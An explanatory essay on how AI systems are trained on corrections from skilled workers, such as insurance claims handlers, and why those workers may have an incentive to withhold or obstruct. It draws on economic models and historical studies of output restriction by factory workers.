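# Training AI on corrections from workers whose jobs it is meant to replace

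## How workers' corrections train AI, and where the conflict of interest arises

Companies that build AI systems for skilled work train them partly on published text and partly on corrections from people who do the work. Corrections here include edits to an AI's drafts, ratings of its answers, worked examples, scoring guides and explanations. The people who supply them are feedback workers, whether they are employees or contractors, and many practise the trade that the AI system is learning. If the training succeeds, employers may need fewer people in that trade, so feedback workers who are well placed to improve the system can have a reason not to improve it.

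Suppose a homeowner reports a ruined kitchen floor, and an insurer's AI system drafts a refusal because the policy excludes slow leaks. A claims handler looks at the photographs, sees clean boards around a split hose, and concludes that the hose burst that week. She changes the refusal to an acceptance and cuts the repair estimate by $600, because the builder priced the whole floor and only half of it is wet. After she sends the letter, the insurer uses both the AI's draft and her version to train the next version of the system.

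Companies do buy this kind of work, though the insurer in the example is imaginary. Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023 that supplies experts to AI laboratories, sought claims professionals in about August 2026 to invent realistic claims, write "golden" reference answers and grade an AI's attempts. The tasks in its *Senior Multiline Claims Examiner* listing include spotting premature conclusions and omitted investigative steps, as the handler did with the kitchen floor.

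### What happens to one edit

A developer can train the model to imitate the handler's edited letter, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The model is given the claim file, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of her letter. Over many claims, its drafts become more like the letters handlers send. But the model learns only from the finished letter, so her reason for looking at the boards around the hose is in the training data only if she wrote it down.

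The developer can also treat the draft and the edit as a pair in which a person preferred one letter to the other. The developer uses such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores letters. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers the edit is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the edit's score minus the draft's. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the claims model writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring letters more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The handler's judgement then influences letters that no person has read. But a single pair does not show whether her letter was better because of the coverage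 decision, the $600 or the tone, so the reward model has to learn this from many pairs.

The developer can instead put the edit in a test set. The developer then keeps the claim out of training, has the next version of the system decide it, and compares the result with the handler's decision. This doesn't train the model, but it changes the developer's opinion of the model and perhaps the insurer's willingness to let the system settle claims alone.

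Developers can use scoring guides, or rubrics, to both train and test AI. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing them to designing the bar exam for lawyers. In its *Insurance Expert* listing, Mercor tells applicants that their standards "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". A line such as "the letter names the policy clause it relies on" can score thousands of letters, so one person's rubric has a much wider effect than one person's edit.

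### Who gains, and who could lose a job

The conflict of interest depends on who collects the corrections. AI laboratories mostly get them through data firms, which hire professionals on short contracts. The laboratory gets a better model and the data firm earns a fee. In insurance, for example, Mercor's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, a listing from about November 2025, openly gives the purpose as AI systems that can understand, simulate and automate complex insurance operations. Insurers gain later, when they can buy the model. The possible losers are claims handlers everywhere, most of whom never took part. The link between a contractor's corrections and her own day job is weak, because her corrections are a few among thousands and any product may be months away.

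For a worker who trains AI, a more immediate worry is losing the training contract. Khaleda Khan, a Canadian journalist, spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts and tracing invented facts in the chatbot Grok. She then learned that the company would not renew her contract, and ended up competing with AI as a freelancer, as she told the Reuters Institute for *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech pathologist who trained language models for Mercor, found that the model learned her corrections within about a week, making them unnecessary, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026).

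An employee who corrects her own employer's tool is much closer to the consequences. The employer gains directly, through faster work or a smaller payroll, while the employee and her colleagues risk losing their jobs. If a dozen handlers supply all the edits, one person's share is large enough to matter. Workers can also be harmed without losing their jobs. In *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training*, the law professor Valerio De Stefano retells the case of an academic editor whose employer asked her to correct the work of new "assistant editors". He reports that she found out only later that the assistants were an AI system. Her fee then fell, although she said that fixing the system's errors could take longer than editing from scratch.

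This arrangement is likely to spread. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (November 2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced a push to serve ordinary employers. He argued that a company can further train a capable open model for a fraction of what the leading laboratories spend. He was announcing a funding round and had a service to sell, but if he is right about the cost, an insurer would not need to be large to train a model on its own handlers' edits.

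Some employees supply training data just by working, without correcting anything. Employers have long studied how people do their jobs, as Frederick Taylor did with a stopwatch, but software can record everyone all day, as Meta plans to do with some employees' clicks and keystrokes. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) gives examples already in use. Customer-service models learn from call transcripts, sometimes labeled to identify the top performers, and office software learns routine tasks from recordings of employees' screens. NYU trained a medical model on a decade of notes by its own doctors and nurses. In the paper's survey of 1,039 American workers, 35% believed that their employer recorded audio of their work and 26% that it recorded their screens, though employers don't necessarily train models on what they record.

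Here the employer gains again, and so may less skilled colleagues, who get a tool that has learned the best workers' habits. The best workers have the most to lose because AI firms ask for their records. How much a worker's record affects her own job varies widely, since it may be one of thousands or the main source for a system that copies one specialist. The worker makes no separate corrections that she could decline to give, so she can hold something back only by changing how she works. De Stefano calls the arrangement "stealth wage theft" because the employer gets both the day's work and the training material for one wage.

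Feedback workers seem to distinguish between a threat to their trade and a threat to their own jobs. De Stefano reports that in a survey of American AI data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a union, 52% said they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% said they were training it to replace their own. The survey measured beliefs, and the union has a stake in the matter, but the gap is what one would expect if contractors think AI mostly threatens other people's jobs.

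### The contractor market in 2025 and 2026

Data firms once relied on low-paid workers overseas to tag images. By 2026 they were recruiting mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs. Late in 2025, Data Phoenix put the data firm Mercor's payments at over $1.5 million a day, shared among more than 30,000 contractors who earned $85 an hour on average. By the summer of 2026 the daily total had passed $4 million, for about the same number of people, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and at $20 billion in November 2026, when it raised another $750 million. Human Resources Director reports that annualised revenue at its rival Handshake, a recruiting firm that moved into training data, rose from $550 million at the start of 2026 to more than $1 billion in April.

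Those totals average out to roughly $50 per contractor per day in late 2025, or about 35 minutes of work at the average rate, and still only about $130 by mid-2026. So most of these people probably worked a few hours here and there, and many must have had another income, quite possibly from the trade they were teaching. They are also easy to replace, because Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network.

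Pay varies widely. In January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and a few contractors elsewhere in the market made $1,000. In November, Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) described platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. Rates can also drop with little warning. Wilkins's *Short Changed* describes AI companies, including Mercor, scrapping thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower pay.

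The work pays claims handlers well, but only briefly. The 2025 listing paid $60 to $100 an hour and the 2026 one $80. Mercor's survey about the occupation, *Insurance Claims Adjuster*, pays $37 an hour, a rate Mercor says it sets in proportion to the trade's expected wage. The 2025 project ran for about six weeks at 30 hours a week or more. At 30 hours a week, it paid $10,800 to $18,000, which is about what seven to twelve weeks of full-time work would pay at $37 an hour, but small compared with the earnings from a career.

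### Why developers still want what people know

This market is growing even though the models of late 2026 can do a great deal of professional work without help, partly because of tacit knowledge. The term, associated with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, refers to know-how that people use but have not written down and may find hard to state. The handler who glanced at the boards around the hose might struggle to list everything she looks for. Some of what an adjuster knows, such as the housing and construction costs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions, is easy to find in print. But a model cannot use general reasoning to work out which local builders pad their estimates if it has never encountered that information.

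Cullen and colleagues asked workers whether they had expertise that was missing from their employer's documents and training materials and that the employer might lose if they left. In areas such as client interaction, project management and data analysis, over 80% said they had at least some, and at least 40% said "a lot". Workers may overstate their expertise, but the answers suggest that much of the knowledge a firm relies on is not written down. Cullen and colleagues grant that advanced systems might one day learn such knowledge without help, but they expect that showing a system examples from people who already have it will usually be cheaper.

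Getting workers to spell out their expertise takes effort. For one claims role, Mercor wanted adjusters who could explain their reasoning step by step and turn it into fixed scoring rules. Bettina Blass, a German journalist, spent a year and a half writing rules for an AI editing tool, including the inverted pyramid, the convention that a news story puts the most important facts first. Any textbook has that convention, but it is harder to write a rule for deciding which fact is most important on a given day.

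Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, and the market's growth so far fits his claim. But growing demand overall does not mean that any one expert stays in demand, as Perez Sands discovered within a week.

### Withholding, distortion, obstruction and carelessness

The handler can fail to teach the system in several ways, which call for different remedies. Withholding means leaving out what she knows, as when she notices that the draft overpays for the floor by $600 but lets it through, or fixes the figure but leaves the box for her reasons empty. Distortion means giving a correction she believes is wrong or misleading, as when the draft rightly accepts a claim for a burst pipe and she marks the acceptance as an error. A worker's feedback is strategic when she withholds or distorts in order to affect her own future.

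Obstruction means doing the job well while preventing the AI system from learning how. The handler settles the homeowner's claim for the right amount, so the insurer can't fault the result. But she works out the settlement in a call from her own phone and writes only "resolved after discussion" in the file, so the next version of the system learns nothing about how she reached it.

She could also let the error through by carelessness, without intending to. Late in the afternoon, with forty drafts to clear, she approves the kitchen floor without opening the photographs. The $600 error goes through, and the record is identical to the one from when she noticed the error and kept quiet.

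This leaves two questions. Do feedback workers act on the incentive to shape their corrections to protect themselves? If some do, could a developer who sees only their work tell them apart from people who were tired, hurried or honestly mistaken?

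## Working out when a worker gains by holding back

Holding back takes effort and carries some risk, so a purely self-interested worker will do it when it protects something worth more to her than the effort and risk. Economists have recently used two different models to work out when this happens. In one, the worker loses her job once the AI system has learned it. In the other, she keeps the job, but her employer can bargain down her pay. The models can't show that real workers behave this way, but they suggest that the incentive is much stronger for some feedback workers than for others, and that it is close to zero for most contractors.

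### When finished training ends the job

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) builds on Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's explanation of why firms pay more than they need to fill a job. An employer can't watch everyone all the time, and a worker who could easily get an equally good job would lose nothing if she were fired for idling. So the employer pays enough to make the job worth keeping. The worker's rent is how much better off she is in the job than in her best alternative, counted here as a lump sum.

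Gans and Landry add to this an AI system that learns the job from the person doing it. The worker has three choices. She can shirk, which takes no effort, produces nothing and gives the system nothing to learn from. She can cooperate, working properly and letting the system learn. Or she can obstruct, doing the work but keeping the system from learning, like the claims handler who settled a claim from her own phone. If the training finishes, the job ends. In the basic version, the employer pays only a wage, and unemployment is worth nothing to the worker.

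The formulas and dollar figures below are a reconstruction from those assumptions, not Gans and Landry's own working, but they lead to the results the two economists describe.

The first case has no AI. Suppose the handler would need $10,000 a year (c) to compensate her for the effort of working properly, and the insurer catches a shirker at a rate of 2 a year (s), or after six months on average. A week of shirking then saves her about $192 of effort and carries about a 3.85% chance of dismissal. She will work only if 3.85% of her rent is at least $192, so the rent has to be at least $5,000. In general, the smallest rent that keeps her working is c/s.

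Now the insurer switches on a system that finishes learning at a rate m of 1 a year, or after a year on average. A week of honest, cooperative work now carries a 1.92% chance of losing the job, because the training may finish that week. A week of shirking still carries a 3.85% chance, all of it from dismissal, because an idle worker teaches the system nothing. Shirking therefore adds only about 1.92 percentage points to her risk, half as much as before. To offset the $192 she saves by shirking, her rent has to be at least $10,000. In general, the minimum rent is c/(s − m).

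The rent doubles because the insurer's threat to fire her is weaker when she will probably lose the job soon anyway. Gans and Landry conclude, oddly but correctly, that the worker gains from the system built to replace her for as long as the firm employs her. Her wage also has to double, because she has less time to earn the larger rent. At an interest rate of 5%, her wage rises from $10,250 a year without AI to $20,500 with AI.

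Higher pay deters shirking but not obstruction. If obstructing takes the same effort as cooperating, the only difference is that a handler who cooperates loses her job when the training finishes, while one who obstructs loses it when the insurer catches her. So she obstructs whenever the training rate is higher than the rate at which the insurer catches obstruction. If the insurer catches it at a rate of 0.5 a year, an obstructor lasts two years on average, so she will obstruct any training that would finish sooner than that on average. A raise doesn't change her choice, because it gives her more reason to take whichever course keeps the job longer.

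The table shows both effects for the same handler. The rents and wages in the last two rows would apply only at an insurer that caught obstruction more often, at least once a year for the first of those rows and at least 1.5 times a year for the second.

| Training rate (m) | Average time to finish | Rent that deters shirking | Yearly wage | Her choice if the insurer catches obstruction at 0.5 a year |
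|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | $5,000 | $10,250 | – |
| 0.25 | 4 years | $5,714 | $11,714 | Cooperate |
| 0.5 | 2 years | $6,667 | $13,667 | Cooperate, but only just |
| 1 | 1 year | $10,000 | $20,500 | Obstruct |
| 1.5 | 8 months | $20,000 | $41,000 | Obstruct |

An employer who understands this will train the system at the two-year pace even if the technology could learn in eight months. Gans and Landry call this pace the obstruction limit. They also find a rent limit, a speed above which faster training raises the worker's rent by more than it adds to the total gain. At a training rate of 1.9 the handler's rent would be $100,000, and no firm would pay that to fill a job that costs $10,250 today unless the finished system were extremely valuable. If a system can only learn quickly, the firm may hire nobody, in which case the job disappears without ever being automated.

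A slow system can have the opposite effect. Suppose a handler's work brings in $10,000 a year but she would cost $10,250, so without AI the insurer wouldn't hire her. With a system that takes two years to train, the insurer might pay her $13,667 a year, at a yearly loss of $3,667, because it would end up owning a system that does the work without her.

Obstruction never happens in this model, because the employer foresees it and slows down. So a developer who finds no obstruction hasn't shown that workers have no incentive to obstruct, since the employer may be training more slowly because of that incentive. But the result assumes that the employer knows how often it would catch an obstructor, and an insurer that has only just begun to train on its handlers' files is unlikely to know. If it overestimates this rate, it trains too fast and the handlers obstruct. A completion bonus equal to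 the rent without AI, here $5,000, would remove both the extra rent and the reason for delay, if workers believed that the firm would pay it.

### When shared knowledge lowers next year's pay

Many workers will keep their jobs after the system has learned from them, and Cullen and colleagues model what happens to their pay over two periods. In the first, the employer and worker agree on a wage, and the worker then decides how much of what she knows to reveal in her work. The employer trains an AI system on whatever she reveals. In the second, they bargain over pay again, but now the employer can use the system if they don't reach a deal.

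Suppose a worker's job produces $100,000 a year, and she and her employer have equal bargaining power. Without an AI system, both get nothing if they fail to agree, so they split the money and each gets $50,000. If a system could produce $60,000 without her, an agreement adds only $40,000. She gets half of that, so her pay falls to $20,000 and the employer's share rises to $80,000. In general, her wage once the system exists is her share of the bargaining power multiplied by the difference between her output and the system's. It reaches zero if the system catches up with her.

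In this example the system never settles a claim. The insurer keeps the handler because she is still better at the job, and total output stays at 10. She loses $30,000 a year only because the insurer could now manage without her.

If she reveals nothing in the first period, the system is worthless and she keeps her pay of 5, so hiding everything gains her 3. Hiding part of what she knows gains her less. If she holds the system down to 4, for example, her pay is 3 and she gains 1. She has to subtract the burden of hiding from this gain, including the effort of using other channels and keeping her notes vague. The later loss matters more to her the longer it will last. Cullen and colleagues let the second period count for more than the first because it may represent many years of lower pay.

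The employer can't solve this problem with an ordinary contract because it doesn't yet know what the worker knows, so it can't require her to reveal it. Nor can either side commit to next year's wage. If the insurer could convincingly promise that her pay would stay at 5, she would have nothing to protect by holding back. The *Labor as Capital* model leaves out any such promise, as most employment contracts do.

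The worker and the employer can both end up worse off than if AI didn't exist. Cullen and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which workers can hide everything they know at no cost. Without AI, each side would receive 5 in each of two periods, or 10 in total. With AI, the worker reveals nothing in the first period. Output in this model equals the knowledge she contributes, so she produces nothing and each side gets zero. The AI learns nothing either, so the second period is the same as it would have been without AI, and each side finishes with 5 instead of 10.

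That proof assumes that workers who hide knowledge also stop using it, which is often wrong. Gans and Landry point out that the workers surveyed by Cullen and colleagues mostly chose to talk off the record or write thinner documentation, and neither has to reduce output. In cases like that of the handler with the phone, the employer loses training data but not current work, so the damage is smaller than in the proof. It is also harder to notice, because the figures a manager checks every week don't change. The core argument doesn't need the assumption, though. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, a March 2026 version of the paper still argues that withholding is rational for each worker but harmful to everyone collectively.

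Gans and Landry expect pay to rise while a system is learning, because the firm sets the wage before training and has to deter shirking. Cullen and colleagues expect pay to fall afterwards. Gans and Landry note that both could happen in the same deployment, with a raise for the people who teach the system and a cut for those who remain once it has learned. Payroll records from one employer before, during and after training would be a fair test of both predictions. Mercor offered claims professionals $80 an hour, about twice the going rate for the trade, but that offer is not a fair test, because most of those contractors were not training a system to do the job they held, and short contracts often pay more anyway.

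### One contributor among thousands

Both calculations so far concern a worker whose knowledge determines whether the system can do the job. Few feedback workers are in that position. Suppose instead that twelve handlers at the same insurer each add the same amount to the output of the system that can produce 6. If one of them hides everything she knows, the system's output falls by 0.5 and her pay is 0.25 higher, or $2,500 a year, which might still be worth some trouble. With 3,000 equal contributors, hiding is worth $10 a year to each of them, which a contractor on $80 an hour earns in less than eight minutes.

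The incentive to obstruct shrinks in the same way. When one handler out of twelve obstructs, the other eleven keep teaching the system, and her job ends almost as soon as it would have otherwise. If we extend the earlier reconstruction to this case, she slows the training rate by only a twelfth. At a training rate of 1 a year, she would gain by obstructing only if the insurer caught it less than once in twelve years.

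Real contributions often overlap, and then one person's silence matters even less. Cullen and colleagues assume that the more a worker's colleagues have revealed, the less she is harmed by revealing her own knowledge. In one of their examples, the system copies the best worker. If twelve equally skilled handlers face such a system, one who reveals everything brings it up to 6. After that, the others have nothing to protect by hiding what they know, so they may as well save themselves the effort. But if nobody has revealed anything, each of them still has 3 to lose by being the first. An office like this can settle into either general secrecy or general openness with the same people and technology, so a developer who samples one team could easily misjudge another.

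An offer of money can easily break this kind of secrecy. If just one handler teaches the system, the insurer saves 3 on each of twelve salaries, or 36 a year, so it can afford to pay her well over the 3 she will lose. The other eleven each lose 3 and receive nothing. A handler who expects a colleague to accept such an offer has no reason to refuse less than 3, since she will lose that amount whether or not she takes part.

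*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this the "Experts' Dilemma" and applies it to whole professions. Experts as a group would gain by keeping their knowledge scarce. But few know anything that no competitor knows, and they bargain in a global market without coordinating. If one refuses to write down how she decides, another will do it for the fee. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each does best by selling, so they all sell and end up worse off than if they had all refused.

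The six-week claims project from 2025, which paid at least $10,800, shows how tempting such work can be. Suppose 3,000 handlers took it and together trained a system that cut every handler's pay by the $30,000 a year in the example. Each handler's own contribution would cost her $10 a year and earn her a fee more than a thousand times as large. But the full pay cut would leave all of them worse off within a year, along with every handler who took no part and earned no fee.

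Catalini and colleagues think this makes the automation of expert work inevitable. In their model, the rate at which knowledge passes from experts to machines depends on the hours experts spend on checking and judgement, multiplied by a "capture rate", or how efficiently digital systems record what they do. When an expert resolves an odd case, the record makes it routine for the next version of the system. They call this the "Codifier's Curse" because the work that makes an expert valuable also uses up her advantage.

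But they treat the capture rate as a property of the technology, when the handler with the phone can lower it herself. The dilemma explains why experts accept training work, but it doesn't show that they give their best knowledge once they have the contract. A competitor can undercut someone who refuses the job more easily than someone who takes it and leaves out the hard part, because in the second case the buyer has to be able to notice the omission. A contractor among thousands gains almost nothing by withholding strategically, but she may also gain little by taking great care. If her corrections are thin, haste or indifference is a likelier reason than strategy.

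There are two exceptions. First, a contractor's share is large, whatever the headcount, if she is the only source for something, such as claims on racehorses, or if she writes the rubric that scores thousands of answers. Second, if the model learns a contractor's corrections within a week, as Carolina Perez Sands found, a small team could prolong its project by releasing what it knows slowly. The team would be protecting next month's contract, which is a more immediate concern than the future of their trade. Their motive resembles the ratchet effect, in which workers hold output down so that nobody raises their targets.

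### When the worker trains her own AI twin

Some workers train a digital twin, a system that imitates them personally and that they use in their own work. Wu and Sundararajan (2025) model such a worker in *Incentives for Digital Twins*. Unlike in Gans and Landry, she chooses how much to train the twin before the employer offers her a contract. The employer sees how well she has trained it, then either hires her to work with it or uses it without her. She can't deceive the employer about the training, so she can hold back only by training the twin less.

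Training costs nothing in this model and makes the work better and easier, so everyone together would gain most if the worker trained her twin as much as possible. Whether that is best for her depends on what the training improves. Take an illustrator whose client can judge the finished picture but can't see how hard she worked. Proper effort costs her $100 a picture. The picture succeeds 80% of the time with that effort and 40% of the time if she lets the twin do it alone. To make the effort worth her while, the client has to pay $250 for a success and nothing for a failure. Her pay then averages $200 a picture, which leaves her $100 after the cost of her effort.

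Suppose that training mostly improves what the twin can do alone. The success rate rises to 90% with her effort and 60% without it. A good picture is now weaker evidence that she worked, so the client must offer a bigger reward, about $333, to keep her from leaving everything to the twin. She comes out $200 ahead. Now suppose instead that training helps only when she is working. The success rate with effort rises to 90%, the rate without it stays at 40%, and the cost of her effort falls to $80. She comes out only $64 ahead, so if she foresees this, she won't train the twin.

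In Wu and Sundararajan's general formula, the worker's gain is the cost of effort divided by (Q − 1), where Q is the success rate with effort divided by the success rate without it. She trains the twin fully when training shrinks Q − 1 proportionally faster than it shrinks the cost of effort. She doesn't train it at all when the cost of effort shrinks proportionally faster throughout, or when Q rises.

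Even when a worker gains from training her twin, she may have reason to stop at some point, because the client may decide that the twin is good enough to use without her. In the first version of the example, hiring the illustrator costs $300 a picture on average and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. If a good picture is worth $2,000 more to the client than a bad one, her contribution is worth $600 and the client keeps hiring her. If it is worth only $800 more, her contribution is worth $240 and the client drops her. She would therefore stop training before the twin got that good. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that people in low-stakes work have the most reason to stop early. Their example of low-stakes work is a meme on a blog, which they contrast with a painting at Christie's.

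Wu and Sundararajan also consider a worker who doesn't look ahead. Her contract is already fixed, and training the twin makes this month's work easier or more successful, so she trains it as fully as she can. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, she may have trained her own replacement. The risk is greatest where training brings the largest immediate benefit, so the most enthusiastic trainers may be the most at risk. Wu and Sundararajan expect such workers to hold back once the consequences become clear. A worker has some protection if her twin goes out of date without new training, because a client who drops the illustrator too soon will see the pictures get worse.

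This is the least tested of the three models, and it depends heavily on payment by results, which few salaried employees receive. It still gives developers a reason to doubt that workers will welcome every tool that saves them effort, since such a tool can also weaken a worker's claim to her pay.

### A checklist for judging the incentive

Taken together, the models suggest six things to look at before anyone worries about a particular group of feedback workers.

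- **Rent.** A handler who earns much more than she could elsewhere has more to protect. If obstruction were no trouble, any rent at all would be enough to tempt her. But keeping two sets of notes is a nuisance, so the amount matters in practice. In the earlier example, with a rent of $10,000, training at 1 a year and detection at 0.5, obstruction is worth $5,000 a year to her, and she would put up with that much inconvenience and no more.
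- **Share of the data.** The useful measure is how much worse the system would be without this person, which a headcount can hide. An insurer with 400 handlers may have only one who understands marine claims.
- **Detectability.** An employer that checks only whether the settlement was right will never catch obstruction, and then even very slow training gives workers a reason to obstruct. Reading a sample of files for missing reasons changes that, although a blank box doesn't prove intent.
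- **Time horizon.** A handler who retires in the spring has little to fear from a system that will be ready in two years, and she may be glad to leave her knowledge behind. A colleague of thirty could face decades of lower pay. Someone who thinks only about this week's workload may teach the system everything, whatever her age.
- **Alternatives.** If other insurers are hiring on similar terms, she can afford to be open. If all of them are about to buy the same system, her alternatives get worse along with her job. She then has more to lose, but her own silence protects her only if the system depends on her in particular.
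- **Professional pride.** None of the three models of individual workers includes it explicitly, though it would work like an extra cost of holding back. It probably matters more for some kinds of withholding than for others. A conscientious handler may find it hard to let a wrongful refusal go out to a homeowner with a ruined floor, and quite easy to leave the box for her reasons empty. Among people who care about their work, missing explanations are therefore a more likely sign of strategic feedback than wrong decisions.

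## What past workplaces show about hidden knowledge and restricted output

Factory workers hid what they could do from their employers long before anyone trained AI on their work. Nobody has measured how common this was in a representative sample of workplaces, so we can't use history to estimate how common it is among feedback workers today. Past cases do show how workers held back, what they hoped to gain and what made them stop.

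### Taylor on the tradesman's main asset

Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management", wanted managers to take over knowledge that had belonged to workers. His *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) describes a factory with 500 to 1,000 men in twenty or thirty trades, each of which had passed on its methods by word of mouth. He called this knowledge "the principal asset or possession of every tradesman". Most of the foremen had been first-class workers, but they knew far less than their men combined. Managers were to collect what the men knew, reduce it to rules and formulas, and give each man written instructions for the next day's work. An insurer has much the same aim when it trains a system on its handlers' edits.

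Taylor believed that workers were already wary of their employers. He distinguished ordinary laziness from "systematic soldiering", or working slowly on purpose. Most systematic soldiering, he wrote, was done with the "deliberate object of keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be ...". He said the problem existed in nineteen out of twenty industrial establishments, and that many men did no more than a third to a half of a proper day's work.

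Taylor had an interest in saying so. One declared aim of the book was to convince readers that systematic management would cure inefficiency, and more waste made his case stronger. He gives no count to support his figure of nineteen out of twenty. Some of his stories also don't concern hidden knowledge. One man trotted home after work, but on the job he walked back with his empty wheelbarrow at a mile an hour, because he was on day pay and didn't want to do more than a lazy neighbour.

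Taylor is more convincing when he concedes that the usual pay systems made it necessary for men to work slowly to protect themselves. His best-known example suggests why. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, labourers each loaded about 12.5 tons of iron a day. Taylor offered one of them, whom he called Schmidt, $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 to load 47 tons. Schmidt would earn 61% more for nearly four times the work, and the company's labour cost per ton would fall from about 9 cents to 4. Any labourer who worked this out had a reason to hide from the company how much a strong man could load.

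He was less sympathetic to men who feared for their jobs. He called it a fallacy that higher output puts people out of work, and pointed out that machinery had made shoes so cheap that the shoe industry employed more people than before. He may have been right about shoes, but his argument is about a whole trade over many years, and a man who slows down is usually thinking of his own job and rate.

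### Eleven months at a drill

Donald Roy's account is much better evidence because he held back output himself. In 1944, as a student at the University of Chicago, he took a job operating a drill in a steel plant's machine shop to pay for his studies. He stayed for eleven months and kept a diary for ten of them, mostly writing from memory after his shift. He told neither the managers nor the other operators that he was studying them. He published the account in 1952 as *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*.

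The company paid operators by the piece, but never less than 85 cents an hour. Roy's hourly earnings formed two separate clusters, rather than the single cluster expected from steady effort on jobs of varying difficulty. In about half of his piecework hours he earned 85 cents or more. In three-quarters of those hours he earned between $1.25 and $1.34, and he almost never earned more. In the other half of his piecework hours, his output was most often worth 35 to 54 cents an hour, but the company still paid him 85 cents.

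The upper cluster came from a quota the operators set for themselves. They believed the company would cut the price of any job on which somebody earned too much. Jack Starkey, one of the best drillers, told Roy that if he turned in $1.50 an hour on a certain part, the Methods Department would arrive the next day, retime the job and halve the price. When Roy turned in $1.31 an hour, Starkey told him that $1.29 was the most he should turn in. So on well-paid jobs the men reached the limit early and stopped. One night-shift operator said he had finished ten hours' worth of work in four. The day shift had managers around, so Starkey had to make the same job last all day.

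Roy called the behaviour behind the lower cluster "goldbricking", army slang for dodging work. When a price was too low to earn a decent bonus, the men saw no point in hurrying, because they would get the base rate anyway. If the job came up often, they might go slower still to force the price up. The operators on Starkey's machine held output of one hinge part to two or three an hour for months, and the company eventually raised the price from 23 cents to 31. One of them, Al McCann, was holding back more than he knew. He had maintained that each piece took exactly 16 minutes, but after he gave up on a further rise, he turned up the machine's speed and was soon making more than five an hour.

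Roy estimated the working time lost in each situation:

| Situation | Basis of the estimate | Loss per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Quota, time Roy actually spent idle | Six months of quota work | 1.4 hours (17%) |
| Quota, compared with the fastest pace he tested | Twenty jobs over ten months | 2.9 hours (36%) |
| Going slow for a better price | McCann's output before and after he gave up | 3.5 hours (44%) |
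| Going slow while the company set a price | One job, on consecutive days | 4.8 to 5.2 hours (60–65%) |

These losses apply only to the hours spent on each kind of work. Roy's idle time under the quota was about 7% of all the hours he worked between March and August 1945. That is far below Taylor's figures, but Roy couldn't measure most of the goldbricking. The quota also cost the operators money. Roy calculated that he could have averaged $2.01 an hour instead of $1.25 on the twenty jobs he tested. He might not have kept up that pace beyond his short tests, but the men were clearly giving up a good part of what they could have earned to protect their future rates.

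Roy judged his own skill to be about average for the shop, but he was only one worker, and the war made the setting unusual. Workers couldn't easily change jobs and the unions had promised not to strike, so restricting output may have been one of their few remaining ways to bargain.

### In front of the time-study man

The time study was the closest thing to training data in Roy's shop. Before the company priced a new job, it timed an operator and looked at how much he had produced. Working slowly could earn him a generous price for as long as the job lasted. McCann told Roy to run his tools slowly, but Gus Schmidt, an operator watching from the next machine, thought even this was too fast. Schmidt warned that the time-study men were clever and would compare the day's total with the speed they saw during the timing, which meant an operator had to work slowly all day to be convincing.

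On one such day Roy made 64 gears. The company then set the price, and the next day he made 150 in seven and a half hours, with the machine at the same speeds he had left it on the night before. He had expected to make 100 at most. A company that relied on the first day's output would have underestimated what he could make by more than half, and asking Roy wouldn't have corrected the estimate, because he didn't know how many he could make.

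Strategy probably doesn't explain the whole gap. During a time study the company paid by the hour, so nobody earned a bonus for hurrying. The operators also worked slowly when they repaired faulty parts, a job for which they expected no piece price. Flat pay was apparently enough to slow them down, even without any plan to mislead. McCann and Schmidt explicitly gave a strategic reason, but a manager with only the production figures would not have known about it.

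Even watching the men didn't settle the matter. Roy once saw the operator next to him standing idle and had to ask whether he had filled his quota or was stretching out a time study. On another evening, during the dispute over the hinge part, a foreman sat behind McCann for at least an hour and saw him working very slowly but without a break. A developer who has only a log of edits knows much less than that foreman did.

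The operators mostly withheld output. The parts they turned in were good, but on the quota jobs they could have made more. They came closer to distortion in the time studies, where they made sure the company's measurements were false. Roy records only one threat to spoil the work itself. According to McCann, Starkey told the Methods Department that without a fair price he would produce the required number of hinge parts, but every piece would be scrap.

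### Quotas elsewhere, and a dispute about motives

Other shops besides Roy's had quotas. Stanley Mathewson's 1931 study of restricted output describes a man in a woodworking plant who found he could easily fit more brass plates than his colleagues. They warned him that if the boss noticed, the whole group would have to keep up with him and the rates would fall. Around the same time, researchers watched fourteen men wire telephone equipment in the "bank-wiring room" at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in Chicago. *The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978) recounts that this group also used social pressure to keep its pace down.

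Elton Mayo, who led the Hawthorne research, thought that such workers couldn't follow management's economic reasoning and had adopted a defensive social code out of frustration. Roy found this hard to reconcile with his own shop, where the men talked about money all the time. He also quoted John Mills, a former telephone engineer, who agreed with Western Electric's reputation for never cutting a piece price. But Mills said that when a job paid too well, the company had its engineers redesign it and then set new terms for the new job. If he was right, the men in the wiring room may have understood their employer well.

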